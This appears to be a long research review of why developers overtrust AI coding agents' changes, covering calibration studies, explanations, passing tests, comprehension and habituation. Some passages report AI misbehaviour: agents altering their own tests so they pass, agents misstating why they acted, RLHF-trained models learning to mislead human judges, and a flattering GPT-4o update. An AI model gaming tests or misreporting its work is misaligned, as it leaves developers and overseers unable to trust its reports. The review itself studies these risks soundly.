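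In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described a task they had done with AI. About 53% of the accounts mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation of the output was associated with how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task, but not with the checks they described. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure whether the code was right, so some of the confidence may have been justified.

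In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), students judged the AI's output perfect in 82% of 962 exchanges. On average, the same student was 0.43 points less confident after noticing a minor flaw. Noticing flaws therefore lowers people's confidence, but this can't help with the flaws they miss.

Few researchers have studied how well programmers' confidence matches their accuracy when they read code. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) counted the measures used in code comprehension studies up to March 2026. Eighty studies scored correctness, but only five had participants rate their confidence in an answer or in their understanding, and two had them rate how well they understood the code.

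Arvan and colleagues compared 44 students' results on eight pieces of code with a difficulty ranking by five senior engineers. The students' ratings of the code matched the ranking only weakly, while the time they took to answer questions about the code's output matched it best. A programmer's sense that code is easy may therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is, although the experiment compared students with experts rather than confidence with accuracy.

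Oertel and colleagues and *(Im)Paired Programming* both found that people who rated their understanding higher did better when tested, which seems to conflict with the results above. But the website study compared people with one another, and a strong programmer may know that they are strong without knowing which of their decisions are mistakes. Participants in both studies had also spent time producing the code they rated.

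### Harder tasks make people look more overconfident

People tend to be most overconfident on hard tasks and can be underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* (1977). It arises whenever confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. An approver who is always 75% sure is overconfident by 25 points on changes they judge correctly half the time and underconfident by 20 points on changes they judge correctly 95% of the time.

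Part of the effect may come from how researchers analyse their results. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) that much of it comes from this. Researchers often sort questions by how many people got them right, so any question that more people missed by chance gets classed as hard and appears to show overconfidence. Confidence scales also have a top and a bottom, which limits how far ratings can follow accuracy.

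The amount of overconfidence an experiment finds depends partly on which faults the researchers choose. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the hidden faults on the billing task but only 8% on another. The hidden faults were also only part of the session. If participants got everything else right, about 80% of all their solutions were correct, and an average confidence near 4 out of 5 might have been reasonable for the session as a whole, though it was a poor guide to the two tasks where they most needed a warning.

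Kaufman and colleagues excluded trivial assertions and made about half of the rest incorrect, so their results have the same limitation. To estimate how overconfident approvers are at work, researchers would need to sample the changes that agents propose there, so that faults are as common and as subtle as in practice.

### Whether weaker programmers are more overconfident

Spinellis expected junior programmers to be at greater risk because of the Dunning-Kruger effect. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that people in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

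Critics reply that chance can produce a similar pattern. Suppose a hundred approvers each judge ten changes, with a 60% chance of judging each one correctly, and each expects to get six right. By luck alone, about 17 of them will get four or fewer right and about 17 will get eight or more. The unlucky ones will look overconfident and the lucky ones underconfident, even though they all estimated their own skill correctly.

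The pattern also appears if everyone guesses that they are a little above average, regardless of their skill. The weakest people's guesses then have the largest errors, but these people are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else.

Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tried to avoid these problems in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020). They compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores, and found little sign that less able people misjudged themselves by more than these statistical effects predict. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths reached a different conclusion in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers* (2021). Their model could produce the basic pattern even if weak performers were as good as others at telling whether each answer was right,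 but it fitted their data better if weak performers were worse at this.

The evidence on programmers is mixed. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the less experienced were not correspondingly less confident. This fits Spinellis's prediction, but the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the same pattern would appear if confidence were unrelated to skill at every level. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy.

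O'Brien and colleagues found that less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. A beginner with little confidence in their own skill may still approve a faulty change because they trust the AI.

### Feeling secure and feeling faster

Before coding agents became common, the best-known evidence of overconfidence in AI-assisted programming was about security. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, short security-related tasks and analysed five of the tasks. Thirty-three people could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other fourteen worked without one.

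On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often than people without it. On a task that involved adding a name and an age to a database, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code that an attacker could exploit by typing database commands into the name field, compared with 7% of those without it. Yet on every task, people with the assistant gave their answers higher average security ratings than people without it did. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average security rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

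The difference in security is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. When Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and corrected for running several tests, the difference was not statistically significant on any single task, and it fell just short of significance for all five together (p = 0.056). Later findings conflict on how secure AI-written code is. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) found that code from AI models was about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as developers' own code, while *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that agents' code introduces more of them. Even if AI-written code were just as secure as developers' own, people who felt safer using it would still be mistaken.

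Developers can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and chose at random whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

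The developers had recorded how long each task took them, and those records could have corrected their beliefs. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, which makes the difference hard to notice. The trial measured beliefs about time rather than understanding, so it doesn't show that the developers misunderstood the code they accepted.

The slowdown the trial found is out of date. In February 2026, METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, published a follow-up with newer tools (METR, 2026). Developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates are compatible with a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to work without AI and 30% to 50% of developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without it.

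Developers may still exaggerate the gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast. In separate questions about how much AI had increased the value of their work, seven people answered ten times or more at least twice. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

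Developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up. TFD (2026) reanalysed the follow-up data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on the tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

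## What explanations, tidy code and passing tests do to confidence

AI agents usually submit tidy code with a description of the change and a report that the tests passed. An approver who knows little else about the change will base much of their confidence on these signals. But a signal helps distinguish sound changes from faulty ones only if it appears more often with sound ones. If an agent describes its faulty changes as fluently as its sound ones, a fluent description should not make the approver more confident.

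### Explanations and the feeling of understanding

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the zipper procedure to test how explanations affect people's sense of understanding. Participants played lenders on a fictional loan website, where a machine-learning model predicted how likely each borrower was to default. A table listed 16 loan requests with the model's predictions. In the version with explanations, red shading marked facts about a borrower that raised the predicted risk, and blue shading marked facts that lowered it.

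The 107 online participants first studied the predictions without shading and rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7 on average. With the shading, the average rose to 4.75. It changed little after they wrote down how the model worked (4.61) and after they answered eight questions about what it would predict for particular borrowers (4.63). On average they answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, when guessing would have given 1.86. After they saw their results, their average rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation.

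Another 40 people took part over video with a moderator. They explored the shaded table for 9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online participants, but answered an average of only 2.85 questions correctly. Writing the explanation did lower their average rating, from 4.60 to 3.95. The online participants wrote their explanations faster, and perhaps with less thought. This difference matters for any tool that asks approvers to explain a change.

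The online participants all saw the plain table first, so part of the initial rise may come from a second look. Nobody took the test before seeing the shading, so the explanations may have improved accuracy a little. The mismatch at the end is a firmer result. People who rated themselves above 4, the rating for knowing how much each kind of fact matters to the model, got two-thirds of the questions wrong.

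The shading was correct for each borrower, but it did not show how the facts combined across borrowers. A description of a code change can be incomplete in the same way, for instance if it gives the purpose of the shop's cache but omits that the cache ignores the weight. Most participants had no practical knowledge of AI, but expertise may not help much. Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which even data scientists took visual explanations of this kind at face value and missed problems in the model or its data.

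### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations can also improve decisions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, with the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

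The highlighted route made no difference in small mazes, probably because people could easily solve those themselves. It also made no difference in medium mazes, although the researchers had expected one. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than when it highlighted the route, and about as many as when it gave no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the highlighted route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand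 to gain. In a large maze, following a highlighted line is far less work than finding the way out, but matching a long list of directions to the maze doesn't save nearly as much effort.

The loan study measured people's sense of understanding and the maze study measured their decisions, but one condition fits both results. An explanation improves a decision when it makes checking an answer much easier than working it out alone, and when the check would reveal a wrong answer. The highlighted route met this condition in large mazes. The loan shading did not, because it explained single predictions and the test was about the whole model. Participants could have tested their ideas by inventing borrowers and guessing the model's predictions, but this took much more work than looking at the colours.

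An agent's description of its change usually makes the change easier to accept without making it easier to check. For example, to check the claim that a cache "reuses earlier prices safely", the approver still has to read the code. Exact English comments also did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues.

Suppose the agent instead listed two prices from its new function: £4 for a 1 kg parcel and £4 for a 20 kg parcel to the same postcode. The approver would see the fault in seconds. But an agent that omitted weight when it wrote the cache may also omit it when it chooses examples.

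Approvers had another advantage in the maze experiments, because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. A written explanation can be convincing throughout and still support a wrong answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that two AI models, told to steer people towards wrong answers, misled them more effectively than humans who were paid to persuade. Coding agents are not normally told to mislead people, so the result shows only how persuasive a wrong explanation can be.

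Some developers rely on an agent's account of its work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents, most of them several times a week. Five treated the plan they had agreed with the agent as an accurate guide to what it then did. Another skimmed the agent's reasoning and summary and was satisfied when the work matched them. That comparison can expose a careless slip, but it will miss a misunderstanding present in the reasoning, the summary and the code. One developer estimated that the agent gave the wrong reason for its actions about 10% of the time, and said it was so confident that "you don't get to know".

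### Tidy code and code labelled as AI-written

Code can also persuade reviewers by its appearance. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) call this "surface plausibility" in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and propose that it makes reviewers look less deeply and catch fewer faults. Clear names and familiar patterns suggest that the author knew what they were doing. That is a more reasonable guess about a human colleague, whose tidy code may reflect care, than about an agent that writes tidily whether or not it has understood the task.

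The proposal comes from blog posts and Reddit threads in which programmers discuss reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues collected these, had an AI model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the claims fit together. They produced a map of 67 suggested relationships between 26 factors. One programmer in the sample wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another that senior colleagues were waving through code that looked idiomatic but contained subtle bugs. The researchers present the map as a theory for others to test. They warn that vocal early adopters and vendors are over-represented in such material, and that AI may have written some of it.

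If reviewers approve tidy code faster, they may be overconfident, or they may simply find it easier to understand. An earlier eye-tracking study found that programmers spent less time looking at code with fewer nested conditions, which fits either explanation. To separate the two, a researcher could put the same fault into a tidy and an untidy version of a function and count how many reviewers find it in each.

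Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that scepticism towards AI can offset the effect of polish. If so, labelling code as AI-written might make reviewers more cautious. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested how such a label affects the way people read code. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

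Participants looked longer at labelled code. The difference was negligible for the simplest passages, but they spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage. The researchers judged thoroughness by how far the eyes jumped between resting points, since longer jumps usually mean skimming rather than close reading. The label did not affect the length of the jumps, yet many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

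Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so their results don't show that the extra time was wasted. Looking longer may have helped, since they cite a study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. Their results do show that a reviewer's impression of having read closely can differ from how their eyes moved.

The interviews partly explain what people did with the extra time. Twelve of the 32 said they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and check the style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A reviewer in the first group could study a passage at length without questioning whether it was correct. One game developer described becoming more suspicious, because strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it,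 but the same complexity in an AI-written function "immediately jumps out".

The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and seven participants checked the code against it. A prompt can be more useful for checking code than an agent's description, because it records what a person asked for, while the description may reflect the agent's misreading of the request.

### What a passing test suite establishes

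Reviewers may turn to tests more readily when they think a machine wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when the researchers presented a change as machine-generated. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected one. The agent that wrote the shop's delivery cache might add this test:

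```python
def test_repeat_lookup():
    first = delivery_cost("LS1 4AP", 1)
    second = delivery_cost("LS1 4AP", 1)
    assert first == second
```

The faulty cache passes the test. This shows only that the function ran without crashing and gave the same price twice for one 1 kg parcel. The test doesn't cover a change in weight, a rise in the courier's prices or two customers checking out together. Adding a check that a 20 kg parcel to the same postcode costs £18 would make the test fail, because the cache would return £4.

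How strongly passing tests support a change depends on who wrote them and when. Tests that the shop's developers wrote before the change are evidence that the agent has not broken the behaviour they cover. Tests that the agent writes with the change are based on the same reading of the request as the code. If that reading is that the courier charges by postcode alone, the agent may write a test that expects £4 for the 20 kg parcel. The faulty code would pass that test and a correct version would fail.

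An agent can also make its tests pass by altering one that its code fails. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that coding agents may modify their own tests. The diff would show the altered test, but approvers who read only the test results would see the same "passed" as they would for correct code.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent proposes 100 changes, of which 80 are sound and pass their tests. Without knowing the test results, an approver should expect 20% of the changes to be faulty. If independent tests catch 15 of the 20 faulty changes, 85 changes pass and 5 of them are faulty, or about 6%. If the agent's own tests reflect its misunderstandings and catch only 5, then 95 pass and 15 are faulty, or about 16%. A pass multiplies the odds that a change is sound by the pass rate for sound changes divided by the pass rate for faulty ones. That factor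 is 4 for the independent tests and only about 1.3 for the agent's.

### Developers who take a pass as proof

Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One always asked the agent to run the tests and show the results, because reading those was easier than going through the code. Another took a pass to mean that the agent "did the job". Developers used failing tests to decide which parts of the code to inspect, so they were also less likely to read code with a fault that no test covered.

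Some of them knew that everything then depended on the quality of the tests. One argued that if people reviewed every test and took full responsibility for it, they could leave the code unread. Approvers would then have less to read, but they would still have to tell good tests from bad ones. Programmers did poorly at a very similar task when they judged assertions in the study by Kaufman and colleagues.

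Other developers compared the answers of two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but an ambiguous request can lead both to the same misreading, and then their agreement raises confidence in a wrong answer. Developers working in an unfamiliar language or library had even less basis for judging the code. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

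Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to the amount of code that agents produce, rather than laziness. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it behaved. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company. The study shows how developers justify their confidence, but nobody checked how often the code that passed was wrong.

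Practitioners differ in how much they trust tests. In the eye-tracking study, one engineer said they would glance at AI-written code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise depend on the test cases. Another developer thought tests and automated style checks would catch most human mistakes, but that AI-written code might pass them and "still be logically wrong".

### A model rewarded for passing easy tests

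Training could make these signals even less reliable. Developers of AI models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. If people approve wrong answers that look right, RLHF may reward the model for producing them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train on, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average.

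Ten students then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Another 35 people judged the answers about passages, with three minutes for each. The researchers tried two rewards for these answers, one based on judgments of the same task and one based on general preferences between chatbots.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
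|---|---|---|
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |
| Answers, judgments of the same task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Answers, general preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Polish did not mislead them either, because the wrong programs were harder to read after training, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. The students could not follow this code, so they relied on their own tests, which misled them when some wrong programs passed them all. Tidy code helped the students find errors. In one example, the earlier model's wrong program was clearly divided into parts, which made the error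 easy to find.

Later work has undermined the claim about training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiments and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. They fixed the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. The programming result was already weak evidence about human approval, since training that rewards a model only for passing two easy tests does little to make the rest of its code correct.

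Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people. A related problem has occurred in a released product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. That episode concerned flattery in conversation and doesn't show that today's coding agents have learned to write faulty code that reviewers will approve.

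The bugs affect the experiment's evidence about training more than its evidence about the students. Before the training, the students approved 29.6% of the wrong programs, even though they had ten minutes per program and could run any test they liked.

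## What people understand of code they reviewed but did not write

Spinellis argues that programmers have to understand unfamiliar code to write it but not to approve it. If that is right, people should understand code they only review less well than code they write.

*(Im)Paired Programming* tested this by comparing students who mostly reviewed code with students who mostly wrote it. The researchers had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half of them, chosen at random, got an agent that proposed edits to their files as diffs and summarised what it had done. The other half got a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets. The researchers did not tell the students that a test would follow.

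Agent users finished sooner than chatbot users and met more of the 15 requirements that the researchers checked. They then did worse on 12 questions that an AI model had tailored to each student's code. Averaged over the four types of question, agent users scored 67% and chatbot users scored 84%, a large difference (d > 0.8, p < 0.002). During the test, students could see only the snippets of their code that appeared in the questions.

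| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Agent users did little better than guessing when they had to pick out their own code from two snippets. But this task tests memory, and an approver has the diff on the screen. The questions about the code's purpose are more relevant to approvers because students could see the code when they answered, and agent users still got more than a third of these questions wrong.

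Of the four tasks, predicting the effect of a change may be the most similar to what an approver does, and the two groups did equally well at it. The researchers suggest that the prediction questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it.

Agent users also had more code to remember, since their game logic averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. Chatbot users who had not finished the game might have received easier questions, but agent users still scored significantly lower after the researchers controlled for how well each student had done on the first task.

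### Extending the game without the agent

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win. Everyone used the chatbot for this, so the students who had used the agent before had to write code too. The two groups did about equally well.

Two effects may have roughly cancelled out, according to the researchers' statistical model. Agent users started with better code, which raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, but they understood it less well, which lowered their scores by about 20. With a small remaining effect included, they scored about 4 points higher overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not randomly assign how well students understood their code, so the estimates of the two effects are less certain than the finding that final scores were similar. If the model is right, a team that looks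 only at how the next task goes could miss a loss of understanding.

The quality of the first game was also a poor guide to how much the student who submitted it knew. Among agent users, those who knew little about web programming produced games as accurate as the experts' but understood the code less well. A reviewer who receives a good pull request can't assume that the colleague who submitted it could explain it.

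For *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao and Haque (2025) had 18 graduate students add features to existing software with and without GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, the students finished faster and their code passed more tests, but their comprehension scores showed no matching gain.

### Accepting edits with little effort

Agent users in the game study could accept edits one file at a time or all at once. They could also override edits by rejecting them or changing the code by hand. If they sent another prompt without doing any of these, the interface accepted the edits automatically.

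The seven students who at least sometimes accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. The 20 who used "Accept All" averaged 66%, as did the 15 who overrode edits, and the six who let edits through automatically averaged 62%. Some students belonged to more than one group. Overriding the agent was therefore not a sign of better understanding, perhaps because students did it when they were stuck.

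Students who accepted edits file by file also already knew more about web programming. The researchers controlled for this and still found lower comprehension among students who relied more on the quicker ways of accepting edits. But they had only 27 agent users and call the analysis exploratory. Careful review may improve understanding, or people who understand the code may find it easier to review carefully. Even the students who accepted edits file by file scored below the chatbot users' average.

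Prompts showed a similar pattern. Of the 27 agent users, 25 copied requirements from the instructions into at least one prompt, and they averaged 65%. The nine who described the code they wanted in technical terms averaged 74%, although their background knowledge was similar. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, but they may have asked because they were already confused.

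### Agent users knew that they understood less

After submitting the game, the students rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how my code works" from 1 to 5. Chatbot users averaged 4.2, and agent users gave lower ratings. This counts against the simple account of overconfidence that a working game and a fluent summary convince people they understand the code. If most agent users had been convinced, they should have rated their understanding about as highly as the chatbot users did.

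The students still preferred the agent to the chatbot. Even chatbot users rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 for future tasks, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. They rated switching between the two slightly higher, at 4.1. One student rarely reviewed the agent's edits despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Another saw the chatbot's value for learning but asked what the point was "when the AI can build it out for you".

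These ratings were fairly loosely related to the students' test scores. Across both groups, students who rated their understanding one point higher scored, on average, about 12 percentage points higher on the comprehension questions, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Students' ratings of how easily they could extend their code accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their scores on the second task.

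Agent users had both lower ratings and lower scores. This difference between the groups explains some of the link between ratings and scores, but is probably too small to explain all of it. The analysis combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how well ratings tracked scores among agent users alone. Their lower average rating might also come from a few students who realised how little they understood, while others did not.

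People also seem to keep track of how much of the work the AI did. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of their submitted code their own, on average, compared with 81% for students who had Google instead of AI. Ownership is different from understanding, but a person who doesn't regard code as their own has a reason to doubt how well they know it.

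### Learning a new library with AI help

Approvers also need general knowledge they can apply to later changes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help hinders people from gaining it. The participants were 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

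Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67% (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports in its summary, *AI assistance coding skills*, that the participants knew a quiz would follow. The researchers had also told them to work as fast as possible, which may have weakened the effect of knowing about the quiz.

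The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think that programmers without the assistant learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors (typically three, compared with one for those who had it) and had to fix them. An approver may get even less of this practice, because a coding agent can run its code and fix many errors before anyone sees the diff.

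The researchers watched screen recordings of the programmers who had the assistant and sorted most of them into six groups by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
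| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The five people in the top two rows had the assistant write code, and on average they scored at least as well on the quiz as programmers who worked without the assistant. So it may be possible to understand code without writing it. Typing the code also seems to matter little, since people who retyped the assistant's code did no better than people who pasted it.

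These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The game-builders who asked their agent for explanations also scored low, which is another reason not to assume that asking questions produces understanding.

Programmers with the assistant reported learning less than those without it. Some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they answered these questions after the quiz, which may have exposed the gaps. Both groups found the quiz about equally difficult, although the group with the assistant scored 17 points lower, so some programmers in that group may not have realised how badly they had done.

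### Developers reviewing an agent's work on their own projects

The people in these experiments were working on unfamiliar tasks. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) instead watched 19 Microsoft developers in projects they had already contributed to. The developers used the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to work on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests.

The developers watched the agent work live for 95% of the responses that changed code. They reviewed the diff after 67% of these responses and read the agent's explanation after 31%. Watching may be enough for a small edit, but it leaves less time to think about each line than reviewing the diff does.

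The developers rejected the agent's changes only 10% of the time, but they weren't necessarily satisfied with the rest, because 52% of their requests for code asked the agent to refine something it had already written. A low rejection rate is weak evidence of careless approval, since a developer may accept a flawed edit as a starting point.

Kumar and colleagues included a category for moments when a developer accepted a suggestion without checking or understanding it but planned to check it later. These developers know that they don't yet understand the code. The delay does no harm if they check the code before the change goes live.

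Developers were satisfied with the result on 11 of the 14 issues where they had written some code themselves, but on only 5 of the 15 where they had written none. Writing code may have helped them understand the problem, or they may have written code mainly for problems they already understood. The researchers did not test anyone's understanding, and satisfaction is a poor substitute because an overconfident developer would be satisfied too easily. Most of the developers were new to agents, and they knew someone was watching.

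Agents are appealing partly because they demand less of their users. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, had 24 developers work on existing software with either GitHub Copilot's agent or its question-and-answer assistant. The agent cut the average time by 62% and developers' reported workload by 57%, but it did not significantly improve the correctness of the code. Developers using the agent went from actively collaborating to passively supervising.

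### Approving without understanding, knowingly or not

Suppose two developers, Priya and Tom, each approve the shop's delivery cache without noticing that it ignores weight. Priya has read the code and believes she understands it. Tom knows he could not follow it, but he approves it because the checkout is faster and he has other work to finish.

Priya and Tom both lack understanding of the code they approved, but only Tom knows this, so only Priya is overconfident about her understanding. Tom may still be overconfident about his decision if he trusts the agent or the tests more than they deserve. If the change does little harm and is easy to undo, he may be taking a reasonable risk. The project's records would show the same approval from both of them.

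Some developers say they approve code the way Tom did. In one survey, half the developers said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand. A developer interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) said that "if the code just works, then you just accept it". Like the Microsoft interviews, these answers miss people such as Priya, who don't know that they have misunderstood.

To distinguish Priya's case from Tom's, a researcher could ask each of them, before they decide whether to approve the change, how many of ten questions about it they expect to answer correctly. The researcher would ask the questions after the decision. If Priya expects to get nine right and gets four, she didn't realise how little she understood. If Tom expects four, gets four and has approved the change anyway, he knew that he didn't understand it well. The prediction has to come before the questions, because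 trying to answer them could show Priya what she had missed. Making a prediction might also prompt people to read more carefully, so the experiment would need a comparison group that doesn't make predictions.

Another approach is to make checking easier or give people more to lose from a mistake. If a colleague offered to review the cache without taking up any of their time, Tom would probably accept, while Priya would see no need. When Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people more for solving mazes correctly, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, so some people probably knew they were skipping a check when the pay was lower.

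A remedy that helps Priya may do nothing for Tom. Priya needs to discover the gap in her understanding before she approves the change, for example by trying to predict the price of a second, heavier parcel. Another hour won't help her if she thinks she has finished. Tom already knows that he doesn't understand the cache, so he would learn nothing new from a question about it, and he might ask the agent for the answer. He needs smaller changes, enough time to read them, or a colleague who can take over the review. If he still has to approve the cache, he could at least record that he didn't understand it, so that whoever next works on delivery prices knows to check it.

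## How approval changes with repetition

People who work with agents approve many changes, and they may check the hundredth less carefully than the first. Habituation means paying less attention to a request or warning because it keeps recurring. Approvers who have habituated look less closely at each new change, and they become overconfident if they still believe they check as carefully as they used to. Several large datasets record what approvers did, but not how sure they felt.

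### Reviewers who approved more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. These people wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025 in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A reviewer there can approve a change, request changes or only comment. The approval rate here is the share of reviews that were approvals. Most of the rest were comments, so a rate of 28% doesn't mean that reviewers turned down the other 72%. A reviewer may also comment on a pull request twice before approving it.

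The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Approvals made up 27.9% of the first tenth and 42.4% of the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of inline comments, which refer to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, 52% of people became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

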